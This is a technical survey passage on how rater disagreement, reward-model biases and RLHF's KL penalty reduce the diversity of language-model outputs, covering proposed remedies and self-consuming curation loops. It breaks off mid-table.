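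### Would different raters choose differently?

Some groups of people might prefer familiar text less strongly than others. The studies below cover paid crowds, census-weighted samples, volunteers and creative professionals. They provide considerable evidence on how far raters disagree, but none measured the output diversity of a model trained on its raters' choices.

For *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety* (2025), Ali, Zhao and colleagues paid 1,095 people in the United States and Germany, recruited through the company Prolific, to rate answers to prompts about gender. Raters of the same answer differed in 85.3% of cases, though this counts "agree" and "strongly agree" on a five-point scale as different ratings. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level, is more informative.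 For toxicity, it was between 0.33 and 0.44 within each group the researchers examined, such as women, conservatives or Black raters, so people in the same group still disagreed a lot.

The groups still differed. Men rated the answers as less toxic than women did, and Black raters found them more emotionally aware than White raters did. Ali and colleagues then fine-tuned seven models on feedback from different groups, and the choice of raters changed the models' behaviour. Training on women's ratings rather than men's, for example, improved the toxicity results by 3.4 percentage points. But the researchers tested only toxicity and emotional awareness, and they set the temperature to zero, which makes a model give the same answer every time. The experiment therefore could not show whether one group's feedback led to more varied answers to the same request than another's.

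Weighting a paid crowd to match the population makes its average more representative, but people in it still disagree. For *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) recruited 23,404 people in the United States and Britain through Prolific, the authors' employer. They spread recruitment over 22 demographic groups and weighted the results to census data. Each participant talked to two unnamed models at once, for at least three turns, and compared them. Age mattered most. A model's rank in an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political affiliation and 1.3 for ethnicity. Magistral Medium, from the French company Mistral, came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 but tenth among Britons aged 55 and over. The study ranked 28 existing models but did not train any. The Community Alignment dataset offers similarly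 broad preference data for training.

Volunteers are cheaper, and they ask their own questions. The French government has run compar:IA, a public website for comparing chatbots, since October 2024. Visitors are unpaid and don't need an account. They type a prompt, read answers from two unnamed models side by side and vote for one. Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues (2026) report in *compar:IA* that the site had collected more than 250,000 votes by February 2026, with about 89% of the data in French. Schools and universities use the site widely, and the team expects over 1.5 million students to use it in 2026 through a national digital skills platform.

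To keep access easy, the site collects no information on age, education or occupation. The team believes that its users are more interested in AI than the general public, but cannot weight the votes to correct for this. It also doesn't report how often users disagree. This would be hard to calculate because visitors use a suggested prompt for less than 6% of queries, so two people will seldom judge the same pair of answers. In a survey of people who had requested the data, eight of the 25 respondents said they used it to train models, but Termignon and colleagues report no test of how varied those models' outputs are.

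Creative professionals might resist familiar work, since their jobs call for originality. In *The Human Creativity Benchmark*, Hopkins, Nulty and colleagues (2026) asked 28 creative professionals from 13 countries to judge AI-made adverts, brand images, product videos, web pages and desktop apps. All 28 belonged to Contra, a network of independent creatives where the researchers work. The professionals compared outputs in pairs, rated them on three scales and explained their choices, which gave about 15,000 judgments.

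How much the judges agreed depended on the kind of work and its stage. Kendall's W measures agreement between rankings, from 0 for none to 1 for identical rankings. For advertising images, agreement rose from 0.35 for first ideas to 0.55 for final edits, as comments turned to checkable matters such as typography. For web pages, it fell from 0.48 to 0.33. By the last stage, all four models were producing pages that worked, and judges increasingly explained their choices by personal preference. Judges also agreed more about whether an output followed the prompt than about its visual appeal. For example, one judge found an advertising image "editorial and stylish", while another found it cheap-looking.

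Hopkins and colleagues conclude that models should be reliable where professionals agree and steerable where they do not. This advice is reasonable, but they evaluated existing models and did not train one on the professionals' choices. With about five judges for each kind of work, one unusual judge can change the agreement scores considerably. They also did not measure whether professionals have less typicality bias than other raters, so whether expert choices would keep a model more varied remains untested.

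### Ratings without a settled preference

All this assumes that raters actually have the preferences their ratings express. Political scientists have doubted the same assumption about survey answers since the 1960s, when Philip Converse found that many people gave almost unrelated answers when asked the same political question months apart. Researchers call an answer with no opinion behind it a non-attitude. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, looked for non-attitudes in two datasets used in AI alignment research.

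PRISM includes 683 cases where one person rated two nearly identical exchanges on a 100-point scale. In 20% of them, the two scores differed by at least 15 points. One person rated the same reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a prompt is, one person rated a request to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls 100 in one wording and 0 in another.

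The researchers sorted 44 inconsistent ratings of identical exchanges by likely cause. They classed 57% as non-attitudes, mostly about content such as greetings, which gives people little to have a preference about. Another 32% were constructed preferences, which people form on the spot from whatever seems relevant. For example, one person rated a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and later at 54, perhaps because it first seemed balanced and then evasive. These percentages cover only ratings that changed by 15 points or more, so they do not mean that most ratings in PRISM are non-attitudes. PRISM's raters also saw other answers alongside the one they were rating, and differences in those answers may explain some of the changes.

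The design of a rating task can make the problem worse. Some people take "helpful" to mean informative and others take it to mean emotionally supportive, so their ratings may differ because they are answering different questions. Ghafouri and colleagues also attribute snap judgments to time pressure, though they did not test its effect. Petrova and colleagues allowed ties, so their results show how often a forced choice would have made participants pick a side. Participants declared a tie in only 10% of comparisons when choosing an overall winner, but in 65% when judging trust, ethics and safety.

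People may not remember which AI answer they chose. In an experiment described in *Aligning to Illusions* (2026), 50 paid participants chose the better of two answers, and the researchers sometimes swapped the answers before asking them to justify the choice. Thirty-nine participants noticed none of their four swaps. This shows that choices are weakly held, but not that they are random, since someone can have a preference and forget it.

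Purely random picks should preserve variety, but the model learns little from them. Suppose people with a real opinion prefer answer A to B in 88% of comparisons, which corresponds to a score gap of 2. If 40% of all picks are coin flips, A's share falls to about 73% and the gap to about 1. When the starting model gives both answers equally often and β is 0.5, training then leads it to give A 88% of the time, compared with 98% without the coin flips.

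Raters' habits for breaking ties are more harmful. If raters have no preference between two answers but pick the longer one 60% of the time, the reward model learns to score the longer answer 0.41 higher. At β = 0.1, a model that initially gave each answer half the time would then give the longer one 98% of the time. Typicality bias, or any other small habit that many raters share, would work the same way.

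### How reward models enlarge small leanings

Reward models can also exaggerate such habits before the generator learns from them. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) found that the answers people prefer are, on average, only slightly longer than the ones they reject, and that length, sentiment and politeness each have a limited influence on choices. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) examined what reward models learn from data like this.

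Researchers examined 2,500 pairs from the Skywork preference data, on which all four of the reward models they tested had been trained. When only one answer in a pair used a list or similar structure, it was preferred 65.5% of the time. When only one used technical jargon, it was preferred 54.4% of the time. These preferences may not be purely human, since Zhang, Yu and colleagues describe the Skywork data as a hybrid.

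Bharadwaj and colleagues then had a language model rewrite answers to change one feature at a time, for example by padding a short answer or turning a paragraph into a list. Three people judged each pair, with 100 pairs per feature. The reward models scored the structured version higher 89.5% of the time and the longer version higher 60.1% of the time. Their rankings differed from the human majority's on more than half of the pairs that tested jargon or vagueness. Across all five features, which also included flattery, having more of a feature correlated on average at −0.12 with human choices and +0.36 with a reward model's choices.

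Structure is a partial exception. When it was the only thing that changed, people liked lists about as much as the reward models did, even though the models' 89.5% is far above the 65.5% in the training data. The models had apparently learned a real preference for structure, but they had also learned to reward jargon and vagueness, which people did not want.

The researchers reduced these biases by adding training pairs in which a padded, vague or jargon-filled answer loses. Average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and scores on a general test of reward models barely changed, but disagreement over structure and flattery rose slightly. They did not train a generator with either version of the reward model, so it is plausible but untested that these models would push answers towards the same format.

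Other reward models have different biases. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports that even leading ones are sensitive to how closely an answer matches the style of particular language models. For images, *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (2026) found that several reward models trained on human choices give higher scores to attractive faces, while two comparison models without such training do not. The bias was weaker in ImageReward, whose instructions to raters emphasized personal taste the least. The instructions may explain this, but these reward models differ in other ways too.

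### Telling noise from taste

If ten people compare a rhyming poem with an unrhymed one and five choose each, the Bradley–Terry model gives the poems equal scores. It does so whether five people love rhyme and five can't stand it, or nobody cares and all ten are guessing. But only in the first case would someone lose out if a language model stopped writing one kind of poem.

If the same people were asked again a week later, raters who prefer rhyme would make the same choice, while those who were guessing would repeat theirs only about half the time. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating questions in this way, as well as rewording them and changing the order of the options. These checks would not catch raters who consistently read "helpful" in different ways, a problem that calls for a clearer question.

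Agreement scores such as Kendall's W can't distinguish differences in taste from chance. When the professionals' agreement on web pages fell, Hopkins and colleagues attributed the drop to differences in taste, and the judges' comments support this explanation. But the four models' pages had also become close in quality, with average ratings between 3.9 and 4.4 out of 5, so the judges may have ranked them differently by chance. Repeating some of the comparisons with the same judges would help distinguish the two explanations.

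Removing inconsistent raters carries its own risk. In PluriHarms, the less consistent half of the raters gave harm scores about 13 points lower than the more consistent half, and filtering out the most inconsistent people changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues take this as evidence that unreliable ratings distort the result, but the filter may also remove people with a more permissive view, some of whom hold it sincerely. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering or down-weighting inconsistent raters produces a better reward model.

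## How pooled choices become one model's behaviour

Raters disagree, sometimes by accident and sometimes because they want different things, but a reward model gives each answer only one score. Fitting the reward model combines everyone's choices, even if no developer decided how to combine them. Training the generator on the scores then changes the balance between majority and minority preferences again, usually by much more.

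### One score for many raters

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, study hidden context, their term for anything that affects a rater's choice but is not available to the reward model, most obviously the rater's identity. They prove that a reward model fitted in the standard way to such data ranks answers by the Borda count, a voting rule that scores each answer by its average probability of beating another answer. This is the same average win rate that let near-duplicates change the ranking in Procaccia and colleagues' test. The proof assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn evenly from all the answers, and a reward model that can give any answer any score.

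For example, suppose raters compare three dinner suggestions. Sixty percent are meat eaters who like steak best, then vegetable curry, then salad. The other 40% are vegetarians who like curry best, then salad, then steak.

| | Beats steak | Beats curry | Beats salad | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steak | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Curry | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Salad | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

Curry gets the highest score, although most people prefer steak. If salad were not in the data, steak would beat curry by 60% to 40%.

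The meat eaters could also win by lying. If they all claimed to prefer salad to curry, curry's average would fall to 40% and steak would come first. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that raters in general have this incentive. Paid raters who never meet are unlikely to act on it, but an organised group on a public voting site could.

Comparisons also don't record how much people care. In an example from the paper, a company trains a chatbot to help school students apply to college, and asks its users whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Suppose 80% of the users are well off and lose 1 point each because they find the information a slight nuisance, while the other 20% gain 20 points each. Including it would benefit users by 0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × 20 = 3.2 points on average. But 80% of comparisons favour leaving it out, so the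 reward model scores it lower and the chatbot learns to omit it.

The Borda count ranks answers by average benefit when people's disagreements follow the same random pattern for every answer. It can fail when a few people care a great deal about one answer. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method that uses only comparisons can always recover the average benefit, so a better algorithm alone would not solve the problem. They also warn that giving more weight to strong feelings could be dangerous, since some people with extreme preferences want harmful things.

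They proposed having the reward model predict a range of scores for each answer. They tested this on HH-RLHF, an Anthropic dataset in which half the comparisons asked for the more helpful answer and half for the more harmless one. In one version of the method, the answers explained 89% of the variation in scores on the helpfulness half and 77% on the harmlessness half, but only 53% when the researchers merged the two. The method therefore detected the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness without any label for it.

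The researchers also tried scoring each answer by the low end of its range of scores. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into a harmful reply, an ordinary reward model scored the harmful reply higher 25% of the time, compared with 13% for the best cautious version. Accuracy on helpfulness fell from 68% to 66%. This caution helps with safety but could reduce variety. A poem that half of readers love and half dislike has a wide range of scores, so a cautious reward model would rank it below a poem that everyone finds acceptable. It may be better to use the range to find questions people disagree on.

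### How a majority becomes near-certainty

The reward model preserves the size of the majority, but training the generator then exaggerates it. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) derives the amount of exaggeration. Suppose a share p of raters prefers answer A to answer B.

1. The reward model's loss is lowest when its predicted win rate matches the raters' choices, so exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = p.
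2. It follows that exp(r(A)) is proportional to p, and exp(r(B)) to 1 − p.
3. The optimal policy multiplies each answer's starting probability by exp(r/β), which is exp(r) raised to the power 1/β.
4. Substituting p for exp(r(A)) gives

new probability of A ∝ starting probability of A × p^(1/β)

and the same formula holds for B with 1 − p in place of p.

In their example, 80% of people prefer A and β = 0.1. The exponent is 10, so if the starting model gives both answers equally often, the odds in favour of A become (0.8/0.2)^10 = 4^10, or about a million to one. The trained model gives A 99.9999% of the time, so the 20% who prefer B will almost never see it.

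Slocum and colleagues report that developers usually choose a β between 0.01 and 0.1. In that range, even a slim majority can take over:

| Raters who prefer A | Share of A at β = 1 | At β = 0.1 | At β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 60% | 98% |
| 55% | 55% | 88% | over 99.99% |
| 60% | 60% | 98% | over 99.99% |
| 80% | 80% | 99.9999% | over 99.99% |

Slocum and colleagues argue that training would make a model use one of two synonyms nearly all the time, even if people only slightly prefer it. This is right for β = 0.01, but at β = 0.1 a 51–49 split in people's preferences would become only a 60–40 split in the model's usage.

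With more than two answers, the formula holds only if the Bradley–Terry model describes people's preferences, which it does not in the dinner example. Fitting the model to that example gives curry a score about 0.31 points higher than steak. At β = 0.1, a generator that began with equal probabilities would suggest curry about 95% of the time, steak 5% and salad almost never. The most frequent suggestion here is a compromise rather than the majority's favourite, but variety falls just as much.

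These figures describe the end point of training, and developers often stop before reaching it. The figures also hold only if the reward model has learned the true shares.

Losing variety can also make a model worse at solving problems. Slocum and colleagues give the example of a hard geometry problem where raters preferred solutions without coordinates 60% of the time. If the problem can only be solved with coordinates, a model that always follows the majority will fail however many attempts it gets.

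### Collapse from a lopsided start

Another factor in the formula, the starting probability, can remove variety even when β is 1. In the extreme case, the trained model's outputs barely reflect a preference that many people hold. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) call this preference collapse in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*.

Suppose the starting model gives answer A 99% of the time and B 1% of the time, but 70% of raters prefer B. At β = 1, the weights are 0.99 × 0.3 = 0.297 for A and 0.01 × 0.7 = 0.007 for B, so the trained model still gives A about 98% of the time. Here collapse favours the minority of raters, because the starting model already favoured their answer. Lowering β to 0.1 would make the model give B about 98% of the time, which exaggerates the raters' 70% majority. No single value of β can be relied on to reproduce the raters' 70–30 split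 across questions, because the value that works depends on how strongly the starting model favours one answer to each question.

Xiao and colleagues checked how lopsided real starting models are by drawing two answers to each prompt from Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B and comparing the answers' probabilities. One answer was very often far more probable than the other, while the reward model's preferences were much more even. They suspect that length partly explains this, because every extra token lowers the probability of the whole text. If so, the comparison probably exaggerates the problem, since the exact wording of a long answer may be improbable even when the model often expresses the same view in other words.

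Stopping training early reduces this bias but does not remove it, since the target is biased. Xiao and colleagues also show that replacing the KL divergence with related measures of distance does not help, because the starting probabilities remain in the formula.

### When a model can no longer take the other side

A model that favours one view by default could still serve everyone if it gave users the other view when asked. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) tested whether models keep this ability, called steerability, after post-training.

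They used CDEval, a set of 2,953 questions about everyday decisions. Each has two reasonable options at opposite poles of one of six cultural dimensions described by the psychologist Geert Hofstede. One question, for example, asks whether to plan a trip in detail or leave it flexible. For each dimension, the researchers trained one copy of a model towards each pole, which gave 12 runs per model and method. They tested the results on questions held out of training, including all those about work and family. They measured three things:

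- **Default** is how often the model picks the trained pole when the prompt names no perspective.
- **Steerability** is the share of questions on which the model picks the right option both when told to follow one pole and when told to follow the other.
- **Recognition** is the share of questions on which the model can identify the option that matches a described pole, again for both poles.

These are the averages for Llama 3.1 before training, after supervised fine-tuning (SFT) towards one pole, and after a repair described below:

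| | Before | After SFT | After repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default towards the trained pole | 50% | 100% | 90% |
| Steerability | 88% | 0.9% | 95% |
| Recognition | 76% | 11% | 94% |

The results were almost the same for work and family, so the models had learned a general leaning and not just answers to particular questions. GPT-4.1 mini and Gemma 4 showed the same pattern.

SFT copies the desired answers directly, so the tests of RLHF and DPO are better evidence about pooled preferences. Dierking and colleagues define β as the inverse of the β used here, so a larger β in their paper means a weaker pull towards the starting model. In the notation used here, the RLHF models' default rose from 52% at β = 0.2 to 69% at β = 0.05 and 90% at β = 0.02. Steerability and recognition also fell faster when β was smaller.

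With DPO, the default shifted almost completely at every β, but steerability stayed above 80% at β = 2 and fell below 25% at β = 0.05. A model can therefore have a one-sided default and still follow instructions to take the other side, at least if the penalty (β) is strong enough.

The researchers then added disagreement by flipping the preferred option on 25% or 45% of the training questions. At β = 0.001, the default reached 93% with 25% flipped, about the same as the 92% with none flipped, but it reached only 70% with 45% flipped. The difference came from the reward models. With 25% flipped, they scored the majority pole higher on at least 83% of held-out questions in every dimension, and usually on well over 90%. With 45% flipped, they were much closer to chance, and the typical score gap was 0.01 or less.

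A minority of 25% thus had almost no effect on the default. But each question had only one label, so the 25% were questions decided the other way. If a quarter of raters had instead disagreed on every question, the reward model's training data would have included both choices for each, and the result might differ somewhat.

The multiple-choice results also overstate how much ability the models lost. When the SFT models had to answer in their own words, a language model rated their position on a scale where 4 is neutral and 7 fully follows the instruction. Told to argue against their training, they scored 5.12, down from 6.28 before training. They followed the instruction less fully, but on average still favoured the side they were told to argue. The RLHF percentages are also less certain, because many of those models put less than half of their next-token probability on the letters A and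 B.

The researchers compared steerability with recognition on each question to find out whether the models could not identify the other view or could identify it but did not give it. When a model failed to follow an instruction, it usually also failed to recognise the matching option. The researchers then trained the collapsed Llama models only on recognition questions, which ask which option fits a described perspective. This restored steerability to 95% and left the default mostly unchanged. The training also worked for answers in the models' own words, although some of the retrained models produced many unusable answers.

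Recognition questions are worded much like steering instructions, so part of the recovery may come from practice on a similar task. In a smaller experiment with political questions from Pew Research Center surveys, SFT lowered steerability from 46% to 31% even though recognition rose from 13% to 33%, so a loss of recognition cannot explain that drop. Recognition training still raised steerability to 66%.

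### Giving variety its own weight

Slocum and colleagues trace the exaggeration of majorities to the KL penalty, which does two jobs with one weight. The penalty equals the cross-entropy between the new and starting models minus the entropy of the new model. The cross-entropy part keeps the model close to text that the starting model finds likely. The entropy part rewards the model for spreading its probability over many answers. Their method, Soft Preference Learning, gives entropy its own weight, written τ here, and maximises

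average reward + τ × entropy − β × cross-entropy

For two answers, the best policy is then

new probability of A ∝ (starting probability of A)^(β/τ) × p^(1/τ)

Setting τ = β gives ordinary RLHF. Setting τ = 1 restores the raters' shares, so 80% support leads to A 80% of the time if the starting model favoured neither answer. As τ rises from β to 1, close splits move toward the raters' shares first. With τ = 0.2, a 55% majority gets 73% of the answers instead of the 88% it gets with τ = 0.1, but an 80% majority still gets 99.9%.

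Slocum and colleagues tested Soft Preference Learning by training Mistral-7B on HH-RLHF with β = 0.1 and values of τ up to 1.1. They compared it with DPO sampled at higher temperatures, using three measures of quality and three of diversity. Soft Preference Learning gave the better trade-off between quality and diversity in all nine pairings of these measures. In six, it also beat DPO with other sampling methods meant to keep high-temperature text readable.

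In one example, researchers asked models for two-sentence stories about a doctor and a close relative. The DPO model called the doctor Amelia in both stories shown. At a temperature of 1.4, one of its stories broke down into fragments of computer code. The model trained with Soft Preference Learning wrote readable sentences about a Dr. Alanna and a Dr. Emma Hughes. Raising the temperature flattens the probabilities for each token, so a long answer has many chances to go wrong. Soft Preference Learning instead flattens the probabilities of whole answers without changing their order, so the most preferred answer remains the most likely.

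With Soft Preference Learning, quality fell as τ rose, and the best results came from values between β and 1, which don't fully match the raters' shares. Ordinary DPO did best on easy and medium maths problems. On the hardest school-level problems, Soft Preference Learning beat it by 10% when each model had 128 attempts, and needed only 84 attempts to match DPO's result with 128. Changing τ also means retraining the model, whereas a user can change the temperature at any time.

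Xiao and colleagues designed preference-matching regularisation to reproduce the raters' shares directly. It drops the starting model from the objective (a cross-entropy weight of 0 in the notation above) and adds entropy with a weight of exactly 1 (τ = 1). The best policy then gives each answer a probability proportional to exp(r), which is the share the Bradley–Terry model predicts. They prove that no other penalty does this, apart from those that differ only by terms that don't affect the result.

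In practice, this version damaged the text. Perplexity measures how improbable a model's text is per token, and lower values generally mean more natural writing. OPT-1.3B's perplexity was 2,344, compared with about 7 after ordinary RLHF. Llama-2-7B was less affected, at 7.15 compared with 5.48 after ordinary RLHF. Nearly all possible strings of tokens are gibberish, so a reward for spreading probability widely favours gibberish when nothing keeps the model close to its starting point.

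The researchers therefore changed the rule so that the entropy reward applies only to text to which the starting model assigns a reasonably high probability, while the ordinary KL penalty applies to the rest. This change reduced the gap between the generator's preferences and the reward model's from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT-1.3B, but the match was still far from exact.

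It is less clear that users would see more variety. In the Llama runs at β = 0.1, the reported entropy ranged from 0.82 to 0.90 with preference matching, compared with 0.92 with ordinary RLHF. The average answer also grew from 131 tokens to between 207 and 256, which makes the entropy figures hard to compare. Xiao and colleagues measured agreement with the reward model on pairs of answers, and this agreement can improve without the model producing more kinds of answer.

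### Choosing different pairs to learn from

Another approach leaves the training objective alone and changes which answers count as winners. In ordinary preference training, a developer who generates several answers might mark the highest-scoring one as chosen and the lowest-scoring one as rejected. *Diverse Preference Optimization* (2025) introduces a method called DivPO, which picks the pair as follows:

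1. The model writes several answers to a prompt, and a reward model scores them.
2. Answers that reach a reward threshold go into a chosen pool, and poor ones go into a rejected pool.
3. The most unusual answer in the chosen pool becomes the winner, and the least unusual one in the rejected pool becomes the loser.
4. The model trains on this pair with DPO.

Suppose five stories about a lighthouse keeper all pass the threshold, and four of them end with a shipwreck. DivPO would choose the fifth, even if a shipwreck story scored slightly higher. In the examples above, training exaggerated small differences in reward, but under DivPO such differences no longer decide the winner among answers that pass the threshold. DivPO also works against typicality bias because it directly favours unusual answers.

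The threshold has to be high enough to keep bad answers out. If the reward model wrongly passes an incoherent story, that story may well win because it is the most unusual. DivPO also isn't designed to match how many people want each kind of answer, so it could produce as many answers for a taste shared by 2% of people as for one shared by 40%.

*Direct Diversity Optimization for Diverse Successful Trajectories in Preference Post-Training* (Ko, Lee and colleagues, 2026) adapts DivPO to agents, models that carry out tasks over several steps. The researchers tested two versions of the adaptation in two puzzle worlds and a simulated online shop, counting completed tasks and different successful strategies. Their own method did better than either version on both measures.

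When two strategies both work, their method sets a target share for each instead of picking a winner. It raises each successful strategy's starting probability to a power, normally 0.5, and rescales the results to add up to 100%. If the starting model uses search 80% of the time and filters 20%, the targets become 67% and 33%. Training moves the balance between successful strategies towards these targets and favours every successful strategy over the failed ones. This requires a clear test of success, such as whether the agent bought the right item, and a way to return to an earlier step and try something else. For essays or jokes, a developer would have to replace that test with a reward threshold, which would bring back the reward model's mistakes.

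### Setting the mix of viewpoints directly

The mix of viewpoints in a model's answers should not always match the mix among its raters. If 80% of a paid crowd favours one side of a political question, a developer may still want to present both sides equally. Dierking and colleagues' method, stance-distribution matching, lets developers choose a target mix. It adds a penalty, with weight λ, for the distance between that target and the mix in the model's answers.

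They prove that the ideal solution changes only how often each viewpoint appears. Within a viewpoint, the model keeps the same distribution of answers as under ordinary RLHF, so it still favours the better-written ones. The share of each viewpoint becomes proportional to

(share under RLHF)^(1 − a) × (target share)^a, where a = λ/(λ + β)

In the example with 80% support and β = 0.1, ordinary RLHF produces the majority view 99.9999% of the time. With a target of 50–50 and λ = 1, a is 0.91 and the majority view's share falls to 78%. A larger λ would bring it closer to 50%.

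The working version uses two language-model judges. One checks whether a question involves the chosen dimension, so that the penalty applies only to questions that do. The other places each answer on a seven-point scale between the two poles. A running tally shows which positions appear too rarely, and answers that take those positions receive extra reward.

Dierking and colleagues tried this in two training runs. In each, they rewarded one pole of one cultural dimension and set a target mix for another. The distance from the target fell from 0.58 to 0.24 in one run and from 1.12 to 0.67 in the other. The rewarded dimension became one-sided as usual, reaching 97% and 91%. The method protects only the dimensions a developer thinks to list, and a judge has to assess every sampled answer on those dimensions.

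The working version also relaxes the goal by comparing the target with the mix across all relevant questions, because measuring the mix for each question would take many more samples. A model could therefore meet a 50–50 target by always favouring hierarchy in questions about school and equality in questions about work. Two people who asked the same question would then get the same view. Dierking and colleagues consider the overall mix the more natural target for broad values, but someone who wants varied answers to a single question would need the stricter, per-question version.

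### Is the minority vote just noise?

All these remedies treat disagreement as worth keeping. If it comes mostly from mistakes, exaggerating the majority preference helps. Suppose everyone would agree on reflection that A is better, but each rater misclicks or misreads an answer 20% of the time. A model that matched the votes would give the worse answer 20% of the time, while ordinary RLHF at β = 0.1 would almost never do so.

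Slocum and colleagues raise this objection to their own method. They report that raters disagree 37% of the time in HH-RLHF, and that researchers think much of this disagreement is random. They suggest this randomness may be why quality fell when τ approached 1. Xiao and colleagues attribute the 37% to a different dataset, collected by Ouyang and colleagues in 2022, and take it as a sign that people's preferences really differ.

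A 37% disagreement rate between raters is equally consistent with mistakes and with differences in taste. If all raters agree on the better answer but each makes a mistake 24.5% of the time, two of them will disagree in 2 × 0.245 × 0.755 = 37% of comparisons. Two random raters will also disagree 37% of the time if nobody makes mistakes but 24.5% of people have the opposite taste. Only further evidence, such as the same people's answers when asked again, can distinguish mistakes from differences in taste.

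There are still good reasons not to rely on a small β to remove noise. It removes sincere disagreement along with mistakes, and it amplifies errors that many raters share, such as a habit of picking the longer answer. Some apparent noise also has a cause that developers could record. When Siththaranjan and colleagues merged the helpfulness and harmlessness ratings, much of the extra variation came from raters following different instructions.

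Xiao and colleagues sensibly propose matching the spread of raters' preferences only on prompts with no single correct answer, where the response depends on opinion or taste. A model asked for the boiling point of water should always give the answer most raters prefer, but keeping what 25% of people chose does much less harm when the request is for a poem. Slocum and colleagues got their best results at values of τ between the two extremes, which also suggests that some sharpening helps, though less than ordinary RLHF applies.

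### Separate rewards and what each user sees

Developers could also avoid pooling people who want different things by fitting a separate reward model for each group or user and training or steering the generator with it. In the Pell Grant example, low-income students would then get the information and others would not.

Separate reward models for demographic groups would solve only part of the problem, because people within the same group still disagreed a lot in Ali and colleagues' study. A reward model for women or for conservatives would still pool those disagreements. Grouping people by their choices would probably work better, but it requires many comparisons from each person.

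Dierking and colleagues describe Group Distributional Preference Optimization, a method by Yao and colleagues that keeps a single model for everyone. The model first draws a belief from a target distribution, then writes an answer that fits it. During training, preferences between answers apply within a belief, so a popular belief does not push out a rare one. The method needs data that labels each answer with the belief behind it, and Yao and colleagues acknowledge that many real datasets lack such labels.

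Personal rewards could make answers more varied across users while each user sees less variety. Suppose 80 of 100 users always prefer A and 20 always prefer B, and the starting model gives both equally often. Entropy, in bits, measures variety:

| Design | Variety across all users | Variety for each user | Answers that match the user's preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pooled reward, β = 0.1 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 80% |
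| One model that matches the raters' shares | 0.72 | 0.72 | 68% |
| A separate reward for each user | 0.72 | 0.00 | 100% |

Matching the share of each answer to the share of people who prefer it gives each user the most variety but satisfies the fewest preferences, because A's supporters get B 20% of the time and B's supporters get A 80% of the time. Separate rewards keep the same variety across the population and give everyone what they prefer, but each user sees only one kind of answer.

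Most people are less consistent than this. Someone might choose a short answer over a long one in 80% of comparisons, and the long one in the rest because they want detail. A personal reward model that cannot predict when they want detail would estimate p = 0.8, and at β = 0.1 the same formula would give them short answers 99.9999% of the time. Outputs would then collapse to each person's usual preference instead of the population's. A larger β or a separate entropy weight would reduce this collapse, as it does for a pooled model.

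This is an inference from the formula, and none of these papers measures the variety of answers that individual users get from a personalised model. Real systems also have more information than a fixed score. A model that takes the conversation into account may detect that a user who usually likes short answers has just asked for a full explanation.

Dierking and colleagues note that if a model were fully steerable, able to adopt any perspective on request, personalisation would mostly mean working out who the user is and what they prefer. Users could also ask for a different view whenever they wanted one. The models repaired with recognition training come close to this in multiple-choice tests, since they kept a one-sided default but could again take the other side when told to. But users can ask for another kind of answer only if they know it exists, and a model that always gives them their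 usual kind makes them less likely to know.

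## Repeated retraining on outputs that people picked

Human choices can shape a model even if nobody trains a reward model or records the rejected outputs. Suppose people save only the images they like, and a developer trains the next model to imitate the saved images. That model will lean towards what people like. If people then pick among its outputs and a third model learns from those picks, the third model will lean further in that direction. Researchers call repeated retraining on the outputs of earlier models a self-consuming loop.

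Earlier studies of such loops left out the picking. Ferbach and colleagues added it in 2024, with Midjourney's upscaled images as their example. They describe one round of the loop in three steps:

1. The current model generates K candidates independently.
2. A person picks one, with the probabilities of the Bradley–Terry model.
3. The next model learns to produce each kind of output exactly as often as it occurs among the picks.

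### One curator, many rounds

These steps give a simple update rule:

next probability of x = current probability of x × K × (chance that x wins)

Here the chance of winning is x's average chance against K − 1 other outputs of the current model. An output that wins 1/K of the time keeps its share, and one that wins more often gains. As K grows, the rule approaches

next probability of x = current probability of x × exp(r(x)) / (average of exp(r) over current outputs)

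For example, suppose a model produces types A and B equally often, and a curator scores them 2 and 0. With very large candidate sets, each round of retraining multiplies the odds of A by exp(2), or about 7.39. A's share rises to 88% after one round, 98% after two and 99.8% after three.

After t rounds, the loop has multiplied each starting probability by exp(t × r) and rescaled the results. The resulting distribution is the optimal policy of RLHF with β = 1/t, so ten rounds have the same effect as RLHF with β = 0.1. A developer chooses β in RLHF, but in this loop the pull towards the starting model weakens every round without anyone choosing this. The exaggeration of majorities seen in a single round of RLHF therefore keeps growing.

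Ferbach and colleagues also prove that the variance of the reward falls to zero. In each round, the average of exp(r) rises by at least

(K − 1)/K × (variance of exp(r)) / exp(highest score)

The average can never exceed exp(highest score), so the gains must shrink to zero, which is possible only if the variance does too. In the end, the model produces only outputs with the highest score.

Some variety can remain, because outputs that tie for the highest score keep their original proportions, as they do in RLHF. Exact ties are probably rare, but small score gaps reduce variety slowly. With a gap of 0.1, two equally common styles would need 46 rounds to reach a 99–1 split.

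### Fewer candidates slow the loop

With small candidate sets, the curator has less to choose from. If a set holds only two images, both are of the same type half the time at the start, and then the pick cannot favour either type. The same example gives these shares for A:

| Candidates per choice | After 1 round | After 2 rounds | After 3 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
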